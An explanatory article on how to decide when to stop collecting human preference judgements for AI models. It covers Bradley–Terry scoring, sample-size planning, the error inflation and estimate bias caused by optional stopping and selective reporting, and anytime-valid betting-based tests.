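# When to stop collecting human feedback and how confident to be in the result

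## What is being decided when feedback collection stops?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a system's output. For language models, the programs behind chat assistants, a person usually compares two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Developers buy these judgements from firms that employ raters and also gather them from their own users. Collecting them takes time and money, so at some point a developer stops and acts on the results. Statisticians have studied such decisions since the Second World War, when Abraham Wald and others at Columbia University worked out how factory inspectors could stop testing early and still control their error rate. This field is called sequential analysis. It starts from the principle, which also applies to human feedback, that the usual error rates depend on the rule for stopping as well as on the data.

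### Two uses of a comparison

Developers use human comparisons of responses both to train models and to measure them. In training, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response, to a collection of human comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could not read every response produced in this last step.

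For evaluation, people vote on two models' answers to the same prompt. LMArena, a public site now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous responses side by side and asks which is better. The same kind of screen can also collect training data, and Lambert notes that whether a user's choice is used for training or only for measurement depends on the product. Stopping an evaluation produces a verdict, perhaps that the new version is better and can be released, whereas stopping collection for training leaves the reward model with whatever errors it has at that point, and the language model then learns from those errors too.

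A single comparison provides very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources, and the rater preferred this second response. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses and the choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater preferred the second response for the name, the advice or its greater length. The preferred response isn't necessarily correct either, since both may be wrong and one less so. Some interfaces ask for a grade, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties, but developers often reduce the grades to a plain choice before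 training the reward model.

### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response, or each AI model, a score s, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(B) − s(A)

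The right-hand side is the logistic function. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as B's score rises further above A's. Suppose A has a score of 1.0 and B has a score of 1.4. Then d is 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and the probability that a rater prefers B is 1/1.67, or about 0.6. Scores of 11.0 and 11.4 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

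Fitting the scores means choosing them so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimises the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(the response that the rater preferred)

With the scores above, a rater who picks B adds 0.51 to the loss and a rater who picks A adds 0.91. If six raters in ten pick B, the average loss is 0.673 at a score difference of 0.4, compared with 0.693 at no difference and 0.713 at a difference of 1. The loss is lowest at a difference of 0.405, where the predicted probability matches the 60%, but this is only 0.020 per comparison below the loss at no difference. Each label is therefore weak evidence of a six-to-four preference, so it takes many labels to detect one.

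Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to compute its public ranking, according to its *FAQ*, and gives each AI model one score. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and training minimises the same loss over all the comparisons. With only two AI models to compare, the Bradley–Terry model assumes almost nothing, since it just converts a win rate of 0.6 into a score difference of 0.405. With three, it also constrains how the win rates relate. If raters prefer B to A 60% of the time and C to B 60% of the time, the model implies that they prefer C to A 69% of the time, which may not be true of real raters. The standard version also assumes that all raters share one set of scores, although, as Liu and colleagues point out, raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

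### Assistants A and B

A developer has an assistant A in service and a candidate B to replace it. Raters see a response from each to the same prompt, without knowing which assistant wrote which, and pick one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies this set-up and discards ties, which can only make a difference harder to detect. Let p be B's win rate, the probability that a randomly drawn judgement is for B rather than A. The developer does not know p. Suppose its true value is 0.6 and the judgements are independent.

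The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no difference to find, here that raters have no preference (p = 0.5). One possible error is to reject this hypothesis when it is true, and so declare a winner when there is none. The error level, written α, is the largest probability of that error that the developer accepts, here 5%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes α as part of a study's design, which the researcher fixes in advance and doesn't change in response to the data. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. It depends on that size, so a test that nearly always detects p = 0.7 may usually miss p = 0.55.

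A confidence interval gives a range instead of a yes or no. If 60 of 100 raters choose B, the standard 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% means that over many valid applications of the procedure, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. Greenland and colleagues stress that it is not a property of any single interval. This interval excludes 50%, so the developer might consider the question settled. But one more vote for A, making it 60 of 101, would move the lower end to 49.8%, and the interval would then include 50%.

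The interval is a fixed-sample method, so its 95% confidence level holds only if the developer chose the number 100 before seeing any data. A stopping rule is the rule, written or unwritten, for deciding whether to collect more data. One such rule is to stop at 100 votes regardless of the results, and another is to stop as soon as the interval excludes 50%. Both can end with 60 votes out of 100, but they lead to false conclusions at very different rates.

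### Three choices that can depend on the data

A team can also make other decisions based on the results so far. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish three decisions of this kind. They study the multi-armed bandit, in which an experimenter repeatedly picks one of several options, as a gambler picks a slot machine, and observes an uncertain payoff. The experimenter can use earlier payoffs to decide which option to try next, when to stop, and which option to report on. All three decisions have counterparts in ordinary labelling projects.

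Suppose that after the first thousand comparisons, a project manager notices that raters nearly always prefer B on poetry but split evenly on programming, and sends them more programming prompts. This is adaptive sampling, and it is useful because evenly matched comparisons provide more information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is, other things equal, proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that B wins. That is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 when one side wins 95% of the time, about a fifth as much. Liu and colleagues review methods that automate the choice of the next comparison, some of which also automate the choice of rater.

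The same manager may decide when to stop. Lambert describes a typical contract for comparisons as weekly batches over six weeks, with smaller contracts costing around $500,000. After each delivery, the manager can look at the results while collection is still possible. If B is well ahead after the third batch and the contract allows it, cancelling the rest could save half the money. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) gives a formal example of such a rule, stopping whenever the gap between two options' averages exceeds a fixed threshold.

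The team then chooses which result to report. It may have tried five candidates against A and show management only the one with the highest win rate. Or it may have tried one candidate, which did best on medical questions, and show only the medical figure. Even if the team collected as many labels as it planned, on the prompts it planned, it still chose the reported number based on the data. Correcting for one choice, whether it is when to stop, which prompts to use or which result to report, does not correct for the others. Each can bias an average, and Shin and colleagues show that the biases do not all go in the same direction.

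### The trouble with a fixed budget

The developer could choose the number of labels in advance and keep to it, so that the data don't affect when collection stops. Researchers who study how to find the best of several options call this the fixed-budget setting. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) contrasts it with the fixed-confidence setting, where the experimenter chooses an acceptable risk of error and looks for the strategy that stays within it using the fewest observations on average. A developer who names an error level of 5% is thinking in the second way, but still needs a number of labels for the purchase order.

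The textbook bridge between the two is a sample-size formula. For a one-sided test, which asks only whether B is better, the version in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, is

n = [ ( z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the null value, 0.5, and p₁ is the win rate the developer wants to be able to detect. The two z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for an error level of 5% and 0.842 for a power of 80%, a common convention. With p₁ = 0.6 the formula gives 153 labels. The developer then declares B better if at least 87 of the 153 raters choose it, which happens in about 5% of such projects when p is 0.5 and about 80% when p is 0.6. The formula's weakness is that it requires a value for p₁ when the developer is still paying raters to find out the true win rate.

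| True win rate of B | Labels needed for 80% power | Power of a plan fixed at 153 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37 | over 99% |
| 0.60 | 153 | 80% |
| 0.55 | 617 | 34% |
| 0.52 | about 3,860 | 12% |

The difference is squared in the formula, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe the resulting dilemma for A/B tests, experiments that show visitors one of two versions of a web page at random. Planners have to name a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference they want to detect. If they set it too low, they commit to a long experiment, and if they set it too high, the experiment loses much of its power to detect smaller effects. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) argues that planners can't reasonably be expected to know the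 right figure, because the true effect and its variance are almost always unknown beforehand.

A developer can set the minimum detectable effect without any data, by deciding how small an effect would still be worth acting on. This resolves the logical problem with the plan but doesn't reduce its cost. A developer who would care about a win rate of 0.55 has to buy 617 labels, even if the true win rate is 0.70 and 37 labels would have been enough.

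In practice, planners guess how strong the preference will be. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models that grade medical answers favour their own, planned for about 114 observations, enough to detect a win rate of 65% with 90% power in a two-sided test (one that looks for a preference in either direction). At a true rate of 55%, the same test and power would require about 1,050. The study used automatic judges and went on to analyse 11,360 rankings, so a wrong guess would have mattered little. A team that pays people for each label is less able to collect so much extra data.

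Differences between models vary so much in size that a guess at one can be badly wrong. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), each with at least 200 non-tied votes. The median pair would need 26 votes to reach 90% power in a two-sided test. Six of the pairs were within ten percentage points of an even split, and a typical one of those would need 506.

Lee advises developers to run a pilot of 30 to 100 votes first and calculate the budget from the result. In Lee's worked example, one model gets 28 of 50 votes (56%), which implies a budget of about 731 votes. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true share is 70%, about 66 votes would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect, however many votes the developer collects. A pilot this small can't settle the budget, but it can tell large differences from subtle ones, which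 is the use Lee mainly recommends.

Suppose the developer has bought the 153 labels and 86 raters chose B, one short of the threshold. Buying fifty more labels and testing again would add information about p, but it would also make the sample size depend on the data. The 5% error level was set for a rule that stops at 153 labels whatever the votes are. Anytime-valid methods let the developer buy more labels after seeing the results, because they keep their error level at all sample sizes at once.

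## What goes wrong when the data decide when to stop?

Suppose the developer who fell one vote short always buys fifty more labels and tests again when the first 153 fail to show that B is better. If raters have no preference, about 5% of such projects reach a false conclusion at the first test. The rest continue to 203 labels, where a 5% test requires 114 votes for B, and some reach that number. In total, about 7% of projects falsely conclude that B is better. The figure stays below 10% because the second test reuses the first 153 votes, so the two tests tend to agree. Under this rule, the second test can only add false conclusions, because a project that stopped after the first test collects no more labels that could correct its result.

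### How the error rate grows

In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Brian Rowe worked out how fast these errors add up. They considered someone who tests after every new observation at a nominal 5%, the level that each test would have on its own, and stops at the first significant result. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of their figures for the case where there is no real difference:

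| Looks so far | False conclusions, single votes | False conclusions, normally distributed measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The rates for votes are lower because votes are coarse. The first five votes all go to the same assistant 6.25% of the time by chance, so none of the first five looks can give a significant result, and many later tests have an actual significance level somewhat below 5%. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) re-created the calculation for votes with 10,000 simulated experiments per setting. Its results were close to the original figures, and it found a rate of 26% for a maximum of 150 votes.

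For a team that checks the results after each batch, the column for normal measurements is the better guide. The win rate in a large batch is almost normally distributed, and if the batches are equal in size, the false positive rate depends on the number of looks and hardly at all on how many votes arrive between them. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes a simulated clinical trial with ten looks, one every 30 patients, in which 19% of runs gave a false positive. With five looks, Skovlund (1998) found a rate of about 14% in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*. A manager who tests after each of six weekly deliveries would therefore have a false positive rate of around 15%, three times the intended level.

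Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that McPherson later presented the result to doctors in a two-page note. Ten looks at the data raise the error rate from 5% to nearly 20%. A stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%, but that threshold has to be set before the first look.

In a survey cited by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) in *False-Positive Psychology*, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop after checking the results. Many researchers, including their colleagues, thought this had a trivial effect on false positives, so they simulated a researcher who compares two groups that don't differ. The researcher starts with 10 people per group, adds one to each group at a time, tests after every addition, and stops at significance or at 50 per group. This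 produces a false positive 22.1% of the time. Testing only after every 20 additions lowers the rate to 12.7%, and also starting with 20 per group lowers it to 10.4%. Testing at 20 per group and, if the result isn't significant, once more at 30 gives a rate of 7.7%.

Simmons and colleagues also plot one simulated series in which the result becomes significant and later loses significance as more data arrive. A result that is significant early therefore might not have stayed significant. Other kinds of flexibility also raise the false-positive rate. A researcher who measures two related outcomes and reports whichever of them, or their average, gives a significant result has a false-positive rate of 9.5%. Taking one extra look at the data as well raises the rate to 14.4%.

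Testing after every vote can name the wrong winner, even if two AI models are never exactly equal and a strict false positive therefore never happens. When raters have no preference, half of the false conclusions favour each side, so testing after each of 100 votes would favour A in about 11% of projects. If B is very slightly better, the figure is only a little lower, and those projects keep the worse assistant on what looks like good evidence.

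Stopping early doesn't always raise the false positive rate. If a developer looks at the results halfway and cancels the project only if B is behind, they can still declare B better only at the planned end, so the halfway look can't increase the chance of doing so falsely. It does reduce power, because some good candidates start badly and are cancelled.

### Looking without limit

With no limit on the number of votes, a false rejection becomes certain. Let D be the votes for B minus the votes for A after n votes, and let z = D/√n. A two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. At any one sample size chosen in advance, that happens in about 5% of projects if raters have no preference. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of independent random quantities, describes what happens along the whole sequence. With probability one, z keeps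 returning to values close to

√(2 ln ln n)

and this expression grows without bound. So z will pass 1.96 at some point, and it will also pass 3, 5 or any other fixed threshold.

A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. If an analyst tests the data after 100 votes, 10,000 votes, a million votes and so on, each sample is a hundred times as large as the last. The old votes make up only 1% of each new sample, so the tests are nearly independent. Each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection. For k independent tests, the probability of no false rejection is 0.95 to the power k, which falls towards zero as k increases.

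The expression grows extremely slowly, though, from about 2.3 at a million votes to 2.5 at a billion. The average waiting time for a false rejection is infinite. If it were finite, the average of D² at stopping would equal the average number of votes, by a standard identity for fair coin tosses, yet this rule stops only when D² is more than 3.84 times the number of votes. Real teams run out of money long before a false rejection is nearly certain, which is why their error rates are more like 15% or 30% than 100%. But no fixed threshold for z, however strict, is safe for a team that may continue indefinitely, so the threshold has to rise as votes come in.

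### Why the estimate moves too

A developer usually wants to know how much better B is, as well as whether it is better. The stopping rule affects this estimate even when the verdict is correct. Shin and colleagues give an extreme example, which in terms of votes is to collect until the first vote for B and then report B's share. Suppose the true win rate is 0.5. Half of all projects stop after one vote and report 100%. A quarter stop after two votes and report 50%, an eighth stop after three and report 33%, and so on. The average reported share is

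1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

For any win rate p between 0 and 1, the average is p ln(1/p) / (1 − p), which is greater than p.

The same authors prove an identity that explains this and covers other stopping rules as well. Let N be the number of votes when collection stops, S the number of those that are for B, and M = S/N the reported share. The developer decides whether to buy each vote before seeing it, so each purchase adds p to S on average, whatever the earlier votes were. Over all purchases this gives

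E[S] = p E[N]

where E means the average over many repetitions of the project. The covariance of M and N measures whether high shares go together with large samples. By definition it is E[MN] − E[M]E[N], and MN is just S, so

Cov(M, N) = p E[N] − E[M] E[N]

Dividing by E[N] and rearranging gives the bias, the average error of the reported share:

E[M] − p = −Cov(M, N) / E[N]

In the example, S is always 1 and N averages 2, so the covariance is 1 − 0.693 × 2 = −0.386. Dividing this by −2 gives 0.193, the gap between 0.5 and 0.693. The proof holds for any form of stopping rule, provided there is at least one vote and the average sample size is finite. If high shares tend to come from small samples, as they do when a team stops on good news, the covariance is negative and the reported share is too high on average.

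A thousand projects of this kind would collect about 2,000 votes. Because E[S] = p E[N], about 1,000 of those would be for B, so the pooled share would be close to the true 50%, even though the average of the thousand reported shares is 69%. A team that wants to summarise many early-stopped experiments on the same quantity should therefore add up the votes, not average the percentages. It should also include every experiment. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) cites work on medical trials arguing that leaving out those that stopped early causes substantial bias, but including them causes little.

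### Which way the bias goes

Shin and colleagues call a stopping rule optimistic if a better result for an option can only make collection end sooner. Such a rule biases that option's average upwards, provided that the data don't also influence which option to sample or report. Stopping when B's share crosses any preset upper line is optimistic. Cancelling when B does badly biases B's share downwards, because it leaves bad results with small samples and gives good ones time to fall back. The halfway check described above therefore distorts the estimate, even though it didn't raise the error rate.

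Adaptive sampling can also bias an average downwards. Suppose a developer compares several candidates and collects more votes on those that are doing well. A candidate that is lucky at first gets many more votes, which pull its average back towards its true win rate. One that is unlucky at first gets few, so its average tends to stay too low. For example, suppose a candidate with a true win rate of 50% gets one vote, and a second only if it wins the first. It scores 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. If it got the second vote only after losing the first, the average would be 62.5%.

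In 2018 Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved that this downward bias occurs under common methods of adaptive sampling, in a paper titled *Why adaptively collected data have negative bias and how to correct for it*. The proof covers only an option and a time chosen in advance, so Shin and colleagues call the title's message misleading for practitioners, who might take a winning option's reported average for an underestimate. They show that for one algorithm, lil'UCB, the reported option's average is always biased upward. That algorithm samples promising options more often, stops when one has had far more samples than all the others together, and reports that one. The upward biases from stopping and choosing outweigh the downward bias from sampling. Their paper leaves open whether this holds for other algorithms that search for the best option.

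Reporting only the best of five candidates biases the result upwards even when every sample size is fixed. Suppose each candidate is compared with A in 100 votes, and all five are exactly as good as A. Each candidate's share has a standard error of five percentage points, and the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth. The highest-scoring candidate thus appears to win about 56% of the time when its true win rate is 50%. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. A team can introduce a similar bias by collecting all the data and then reporting the average as it stood at some favourable earlier moment. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) call this rewinding in a companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*.

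### The projects that stopped early

All these biases are averages over every way a project could have gone. A developer holding one result may care more about projects that ended the same way, and for these the bias can have the opposite sign. Suppose a team plans for 100 votes and looks after 50. It gives up on B if B has 25 votes or fewer, ships B at once if it has 32 or more, and otherwise collects the other 50. If the true win rate is 50%, exact calculation gives these results:

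| Votes for B after 50 | What the team does | Share of projects | Average reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | gives up | 55.6% | 45.0% |
| 26 to 31 | continues to 100 votes | 41.1% | 52.8% |
| 32 or more | ships B | 3.2% | 65.8% |
| Any | | 100% | 48.9% |

Across all projects, the average reported win rate is 48.9%, about one point too low, because the team gives up so readily. But in the projects that stopped early with B ahead, the average is 65.8%, nearly 16 points too high. Those projects reached 32 votes partly by luck, then stopped before more votes could dilute it. The overall bias matters to an auditor checking all of a company's experiments, but a manager who has just shipped B needs to know about the larger one.

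A stricter threshold that restores the 5% error rate doesn't remove this problem. In a second simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, with ten looks and the corrected threshold, the true difference between two treatments is 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimate is 0.53 in the trials that reached significance and 0.23 in those that never did. Over all trials it is 0.45, which is still too high. Robertson and colleagues note that the earlier a trial stops, the larger the bias tends to be, because there is less data. They also report that statisticians disagree about how much this matters in medicine, with some arguing that trials which stop early don't produce materially biased estimates. Planned medical trials often use very strict thresholds at their first looks, so they rarely stop on little data. A team that stops an evaluation when the lead looks convincing has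 no strict early threshold to prevent this.

Trials that run to the end, by contrast, tend to underestimate the effect. Robertson and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the GUSTO trial in which the usual estimate may have been too low, making the new therapy look less cost-effective than it was. They also warn that stopping a trial based on one outcome biases the estimates of other outcomes that correlate with it. If raters prefer longer answers, for example, a team that stops when B's win rate is high will tend to overestimate how much longer B's answers are. Early stopping also leaves less data on other outcomes. One trial of vitamin E in premature babies stopped at about half its planned size because the vitamin seemed to reduce bleeding in the skull. The trial's data had not shown that vitamin E raises the risk of sepsis, which researchers found only later, by combining several studies.

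### What can be repaired afterwards

Collecting new votes is the correction that requires the least knowledge of how the earlier data were collected. The developer decides how many new votes to collect for the chosen assistant, waits for all of them, and reports the share among those votes alone. That estimate is unbiased however the team chose the assistant and whenever it stopped before. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, point out that this method wastes the earlier data and can't be used for options that the team has dropped. They also mention the opposite approach of using only the data from the first look. If the team fixed the size of that first sample in advance, this estimate is unbiased over all projects, including those that continued, but biased among the projects that stopped at the first look.

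To use all the votes, a statistician can take the estimate from the first look and average it over every order in which the votes could have arrived, given the final count and the stopping rule. This removes the overall bias completely, but only if the team set its boundaries and decision rules beforehand. It can also make the estimate much less precise. When collection stops at the first vote for B, the only unbiased estimate of B's win rate that depends just on the number of votes is 100% if there was one vote and 0% if there were more. At a true win rate of 0.5, its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.14 for B's observed share of the votes, which is biased. Because of this loss of precision, Robertson and colleagues say that reducing the bias is sometimes better than removing it.

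A bias-adjusted estimate does this by finding the true win rate that would, under the team's stopping rule, produce the observed share on average. In the same example, a project that stops on its second vote reports 50%. The average report is 50% when the true win rate is about 28%, so that is the adjusted estimate. The calculation requires the complete rule, including what the team would have done at later looks that never took place, because those also affect the average. Another option is a median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Statisticians can derive one even for trials that allow unplanned changes between stages, though this requires special tests that combine the stages.

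Selective inference corrects for the event that led to the result by comparing the data only with other data that would have led to the same choice. The analyst therefore has to know exactly what triggered the stop, but not the rest of the plan. Suppose the team in the table stopped with 33 votes for B out of 50, a raw share of 66%. The corrected estimate is the true win rate that makes a count of 33 most probable among projects that reached at least 32, which is only about 52%. If the count had been 36, the raw share would be 72% and the corrected estimate about 70%. The corrected estimate is very imprecise near the threshold, since three more votes would raise it by about 18 points. The general reason, according to Robertson and colleagues, is that conditioning on when a trial stopped discards any information the stopping time provides about the effect.

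All of these corrections except fresh data require some record of how the team made its choice. If the rule was to stop when the answer seemed clear, and nobody wrote down how often anyone looked or what would have counted as clear, the team can't calculate a correction, though it can still buy new votes. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to decide on a rule before collection begins and to report it. The rule can be arbitrary, they say, such as collecting as many observations as possible before the end of the semester.

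A recent method for AI benchmarks also relies on fresh data. Developers often try many prompts or program settings on a set of test questions, then report the best score on those same questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a correction called SIREN. After the search, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a separate pool of questions. SIREN randomly splits this pool in half ten times, each time using one half to set the candidates' weights and the other to measure the weighted score. The estimate is the average over the splits, and it comes with a confidence interval that allows for the selection.

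The tests covered mathematics and law questions with eleven language models, two search methods and four search budgets, 176 combinations in all. The best candidate's score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. That score agreed with the reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, while SIREN agreed in 167.

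Those figures overstate the winner's curse, because the reference value uses SIREN's weighting of candidates. At the setting used in the main experiments, two candidates that score 30% and 35% get weights of about 49% and 51%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a developer who deploys the best candidate should expect to do better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps can include differences between reporting rules as well as estimation errors. Another method they tested allows a rough separation of the two. It picks the single best candidate on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and repeats this over ten splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the naive ones, which is a better guide to how much reusing questions inflated the scores, although some of that difference may also come from choosing with only half the questions.

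SIREN's guarantee applies only to the finished search and the frozen shortlist, so it does not cover what would happen if the developer ran the search again. It also assumes that the size of the question pool did not depend on the results. A developer who disliked the corrected score and added questions until it improved would reintroduce the optional stopping problem.

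## How can a guarantee hold whenever one stops?

Most after-the-fact corrections need a record of why collection stopped. One can instead choose, before the first vote, a measure of evidence that no stopping rule can inflate. The simplest such measure is the money held by a gambler who bets on B.

### A fair bet on every vote

Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of play money and stakes a fifth of their current money on B before each comparison. A vote for B pays out an amount equal to the stake, so the gambler's wealth rises by 20%. A vote for A loses the stake, and the wealth falls by 20%. After a votes for B and b votes for A,

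wealth = 1.2^a × 0.8^b

If raters have no preference, the next vote multiplies the gambler's wealth by an average of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, whatever happened before. The average wealth therefore stays at 1 however many votes arrive, and it falls if raters prefer A. A large gain is evidence against the null hypothesis that B is no better than A.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes betting as a general way of testing. To challenge a stated probability, one bets against it at the odds it implies, and the factor by which the money grows measures the evidence against it. An ordinary test is an all-or-nothing bet. With the plan for 153 labels, the developer in effect pays 1 for a ticket that returns about 20 if at least 87 raters choose B, and nothing otherwise. If only 86 do, the developer has no money left to bet on fifty more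 labels. A gambler who started with 1 and bet a fifth of their money on B for each label would have 2.07 and could continue.

### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in his 1939 thesis how rarely such a gambler gets rich by luck. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any c above 1

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

The proof uses optional stopping, the principle that nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave it. Leaving is equivalent to staking nothing on every later vote. A stake of zero is also fair, so the gambler's average wealth after n votes is still at most 1. The only requirement is that the decision to leave depends on past votes and not on future ones.

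Now let the gambler leave as soon as the wealth reaches c, and let q be the probability that this happens within n votes. Those cases contribute at least c × q to the average wealth, and the others can't reduce it because wealth is never negative. So c × q ≤ 1, which means q ≤ 1/c. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching c.

Setting c = 1/α gives the test: reject the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. The developer can look after every vote, for as long as they like, and the probability of a false rejection stays at or below 5%. The threshold for wealth never changes, but the number of votes needed to reach it rises with the sample:

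| Votes so far | Votes for B needed at a single planned look | Votes for B needed for a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 35 |
| 100 | 59 | 63 |
| 153 | 87 | 92 |
| 200 | 113 | 118 |

A developer must choose one row of the middle column in advance, but can use every row of the last column. With 62 votes for B out of 100, the wealth is about 16.9, so the developer can't yet reject the null hypothesis, although they could have with a single planned look at 100 votes. If the next vote is also for B, the wealth passes 20 and the developer can reject it.

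The 5% bound is close to the actual error rate here. The wealth is below 20 before the last vote, so it is between 20 and 24 when the gambler stops. For the average to remain 1, the probability of a false rejection must be between 1/24 and 1/20, or 4.2% to 5%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this source of slack "overshoot" and say it is often considered a minor effect.

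The rejection still stands if wealth falls after passing 20, because Ville's inequality covers every moment at once. But the highest wealth so far overstates the evidence, since the gambler could not have known to leave at the peak. Ramdas and Grünwald's review describes an adjustment for reporting the peak.

### How fast wealth grows

If B's true win rate is 0.6, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by

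0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per comparison. This is the growth rate. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln 20, about 3.0, so stopping takes roughly 150 comparisons on average. The number varies a lot between projects, and about one in ten needs more than 300. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove a general version for likelihood ratios under certain technical conditions: the expected number of observations is approximately the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate.

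The growth rate equals the 0.020 drop in average logistic loss when the predicted probability moves from 50% to 60%, because 1.2 is 0.6/0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4/0.5. The gambler's wealth is therefore a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed votes at a win rate of 0.6 divided by their probability at 0.5. Wald built his sequential test on the same ratio in the 1940s. His inspectors followed a stopping rule set in advance, with a second boundary at which they accepted the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, contrast Wald's approach with the modern emphasis on the running evidence itself, which remains valid even at unanticipated stopping times.

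The gambler aims for growth in the logarithm because wealth compounds. At a win rate of 0.6, staking everything on each vote would maximise the average wealth, but the first vote for A would leave the gambler with nothing for good. In 1956 the engineer John Kelly showed that the logarithm is the right thing to maximise in repeated bets. For an even-money bet, the best stake is 2p − 1, where p is the true win rate. That is a fifth of the gambler's wealth when p is 0.6, but it is a poor choice for some other win rates:

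| True win rate of B | Growth rate with a stake of 0.2 | Best stake | Growth rate with the best stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.061 | 0.40 | 0.082 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.55 | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.53 | −0.008 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

If B's true win rate is 0.53, B is better, but a gambler who always stakes a fifth of their current money never reaches 20 in about 70% of projects, no matter how many votes are collected. A badly chosen stake never raises the false-positive rate, but it can make the test useless for detecting small differences.

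### Stakes when the win rate is unknown

One solution, the method of mixtures, is to divide the starting money among several gamblers with different stakes and add up their wealth. Each gambler's game is fair, so the combined game is too, and the threshold of 20 still applies to the total. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, do this for model leaderboards, using stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% by default. If five such gamblers start with 0.2 each and bet on the running example, they have a total of 6.6 after 62 votes for B out of 100. The one who stakes 25% has multiplied their money by 18, and the one who stakes 50% has lost most of it. The total is always at least a fifth of what the best of the five would have had if they had started with all the money. This penalty matters less as the wealth grows exponentially.

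Ville and Wald both used mixtures, and from the 1960s the American statistician Herbert Robbins and his collaborators built many sequential tests on them.

Another solution, which Wald mentioned in passing, is to learn the stake from past votes. The gambler estimates B's win rate before each vote and stakes twice the estimate minus one, as a fraction of their wealth. Using the raw share of votes as the estimate is dangerous. If the first vote is for B, the share is 100%, so the gambler stakes everything and loses it all at the next vote for A, which ends the test. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each side. The gambler then stakes nothing on the first vote and, if that vote is for B, a third of their wealth on the second. When the estimate falls below one half, the gambler bets on A, so this version tests for a preference in either direction. After 62 votes for B out of 100,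 the wealth is only 2.2, regardless of the order of the votes.

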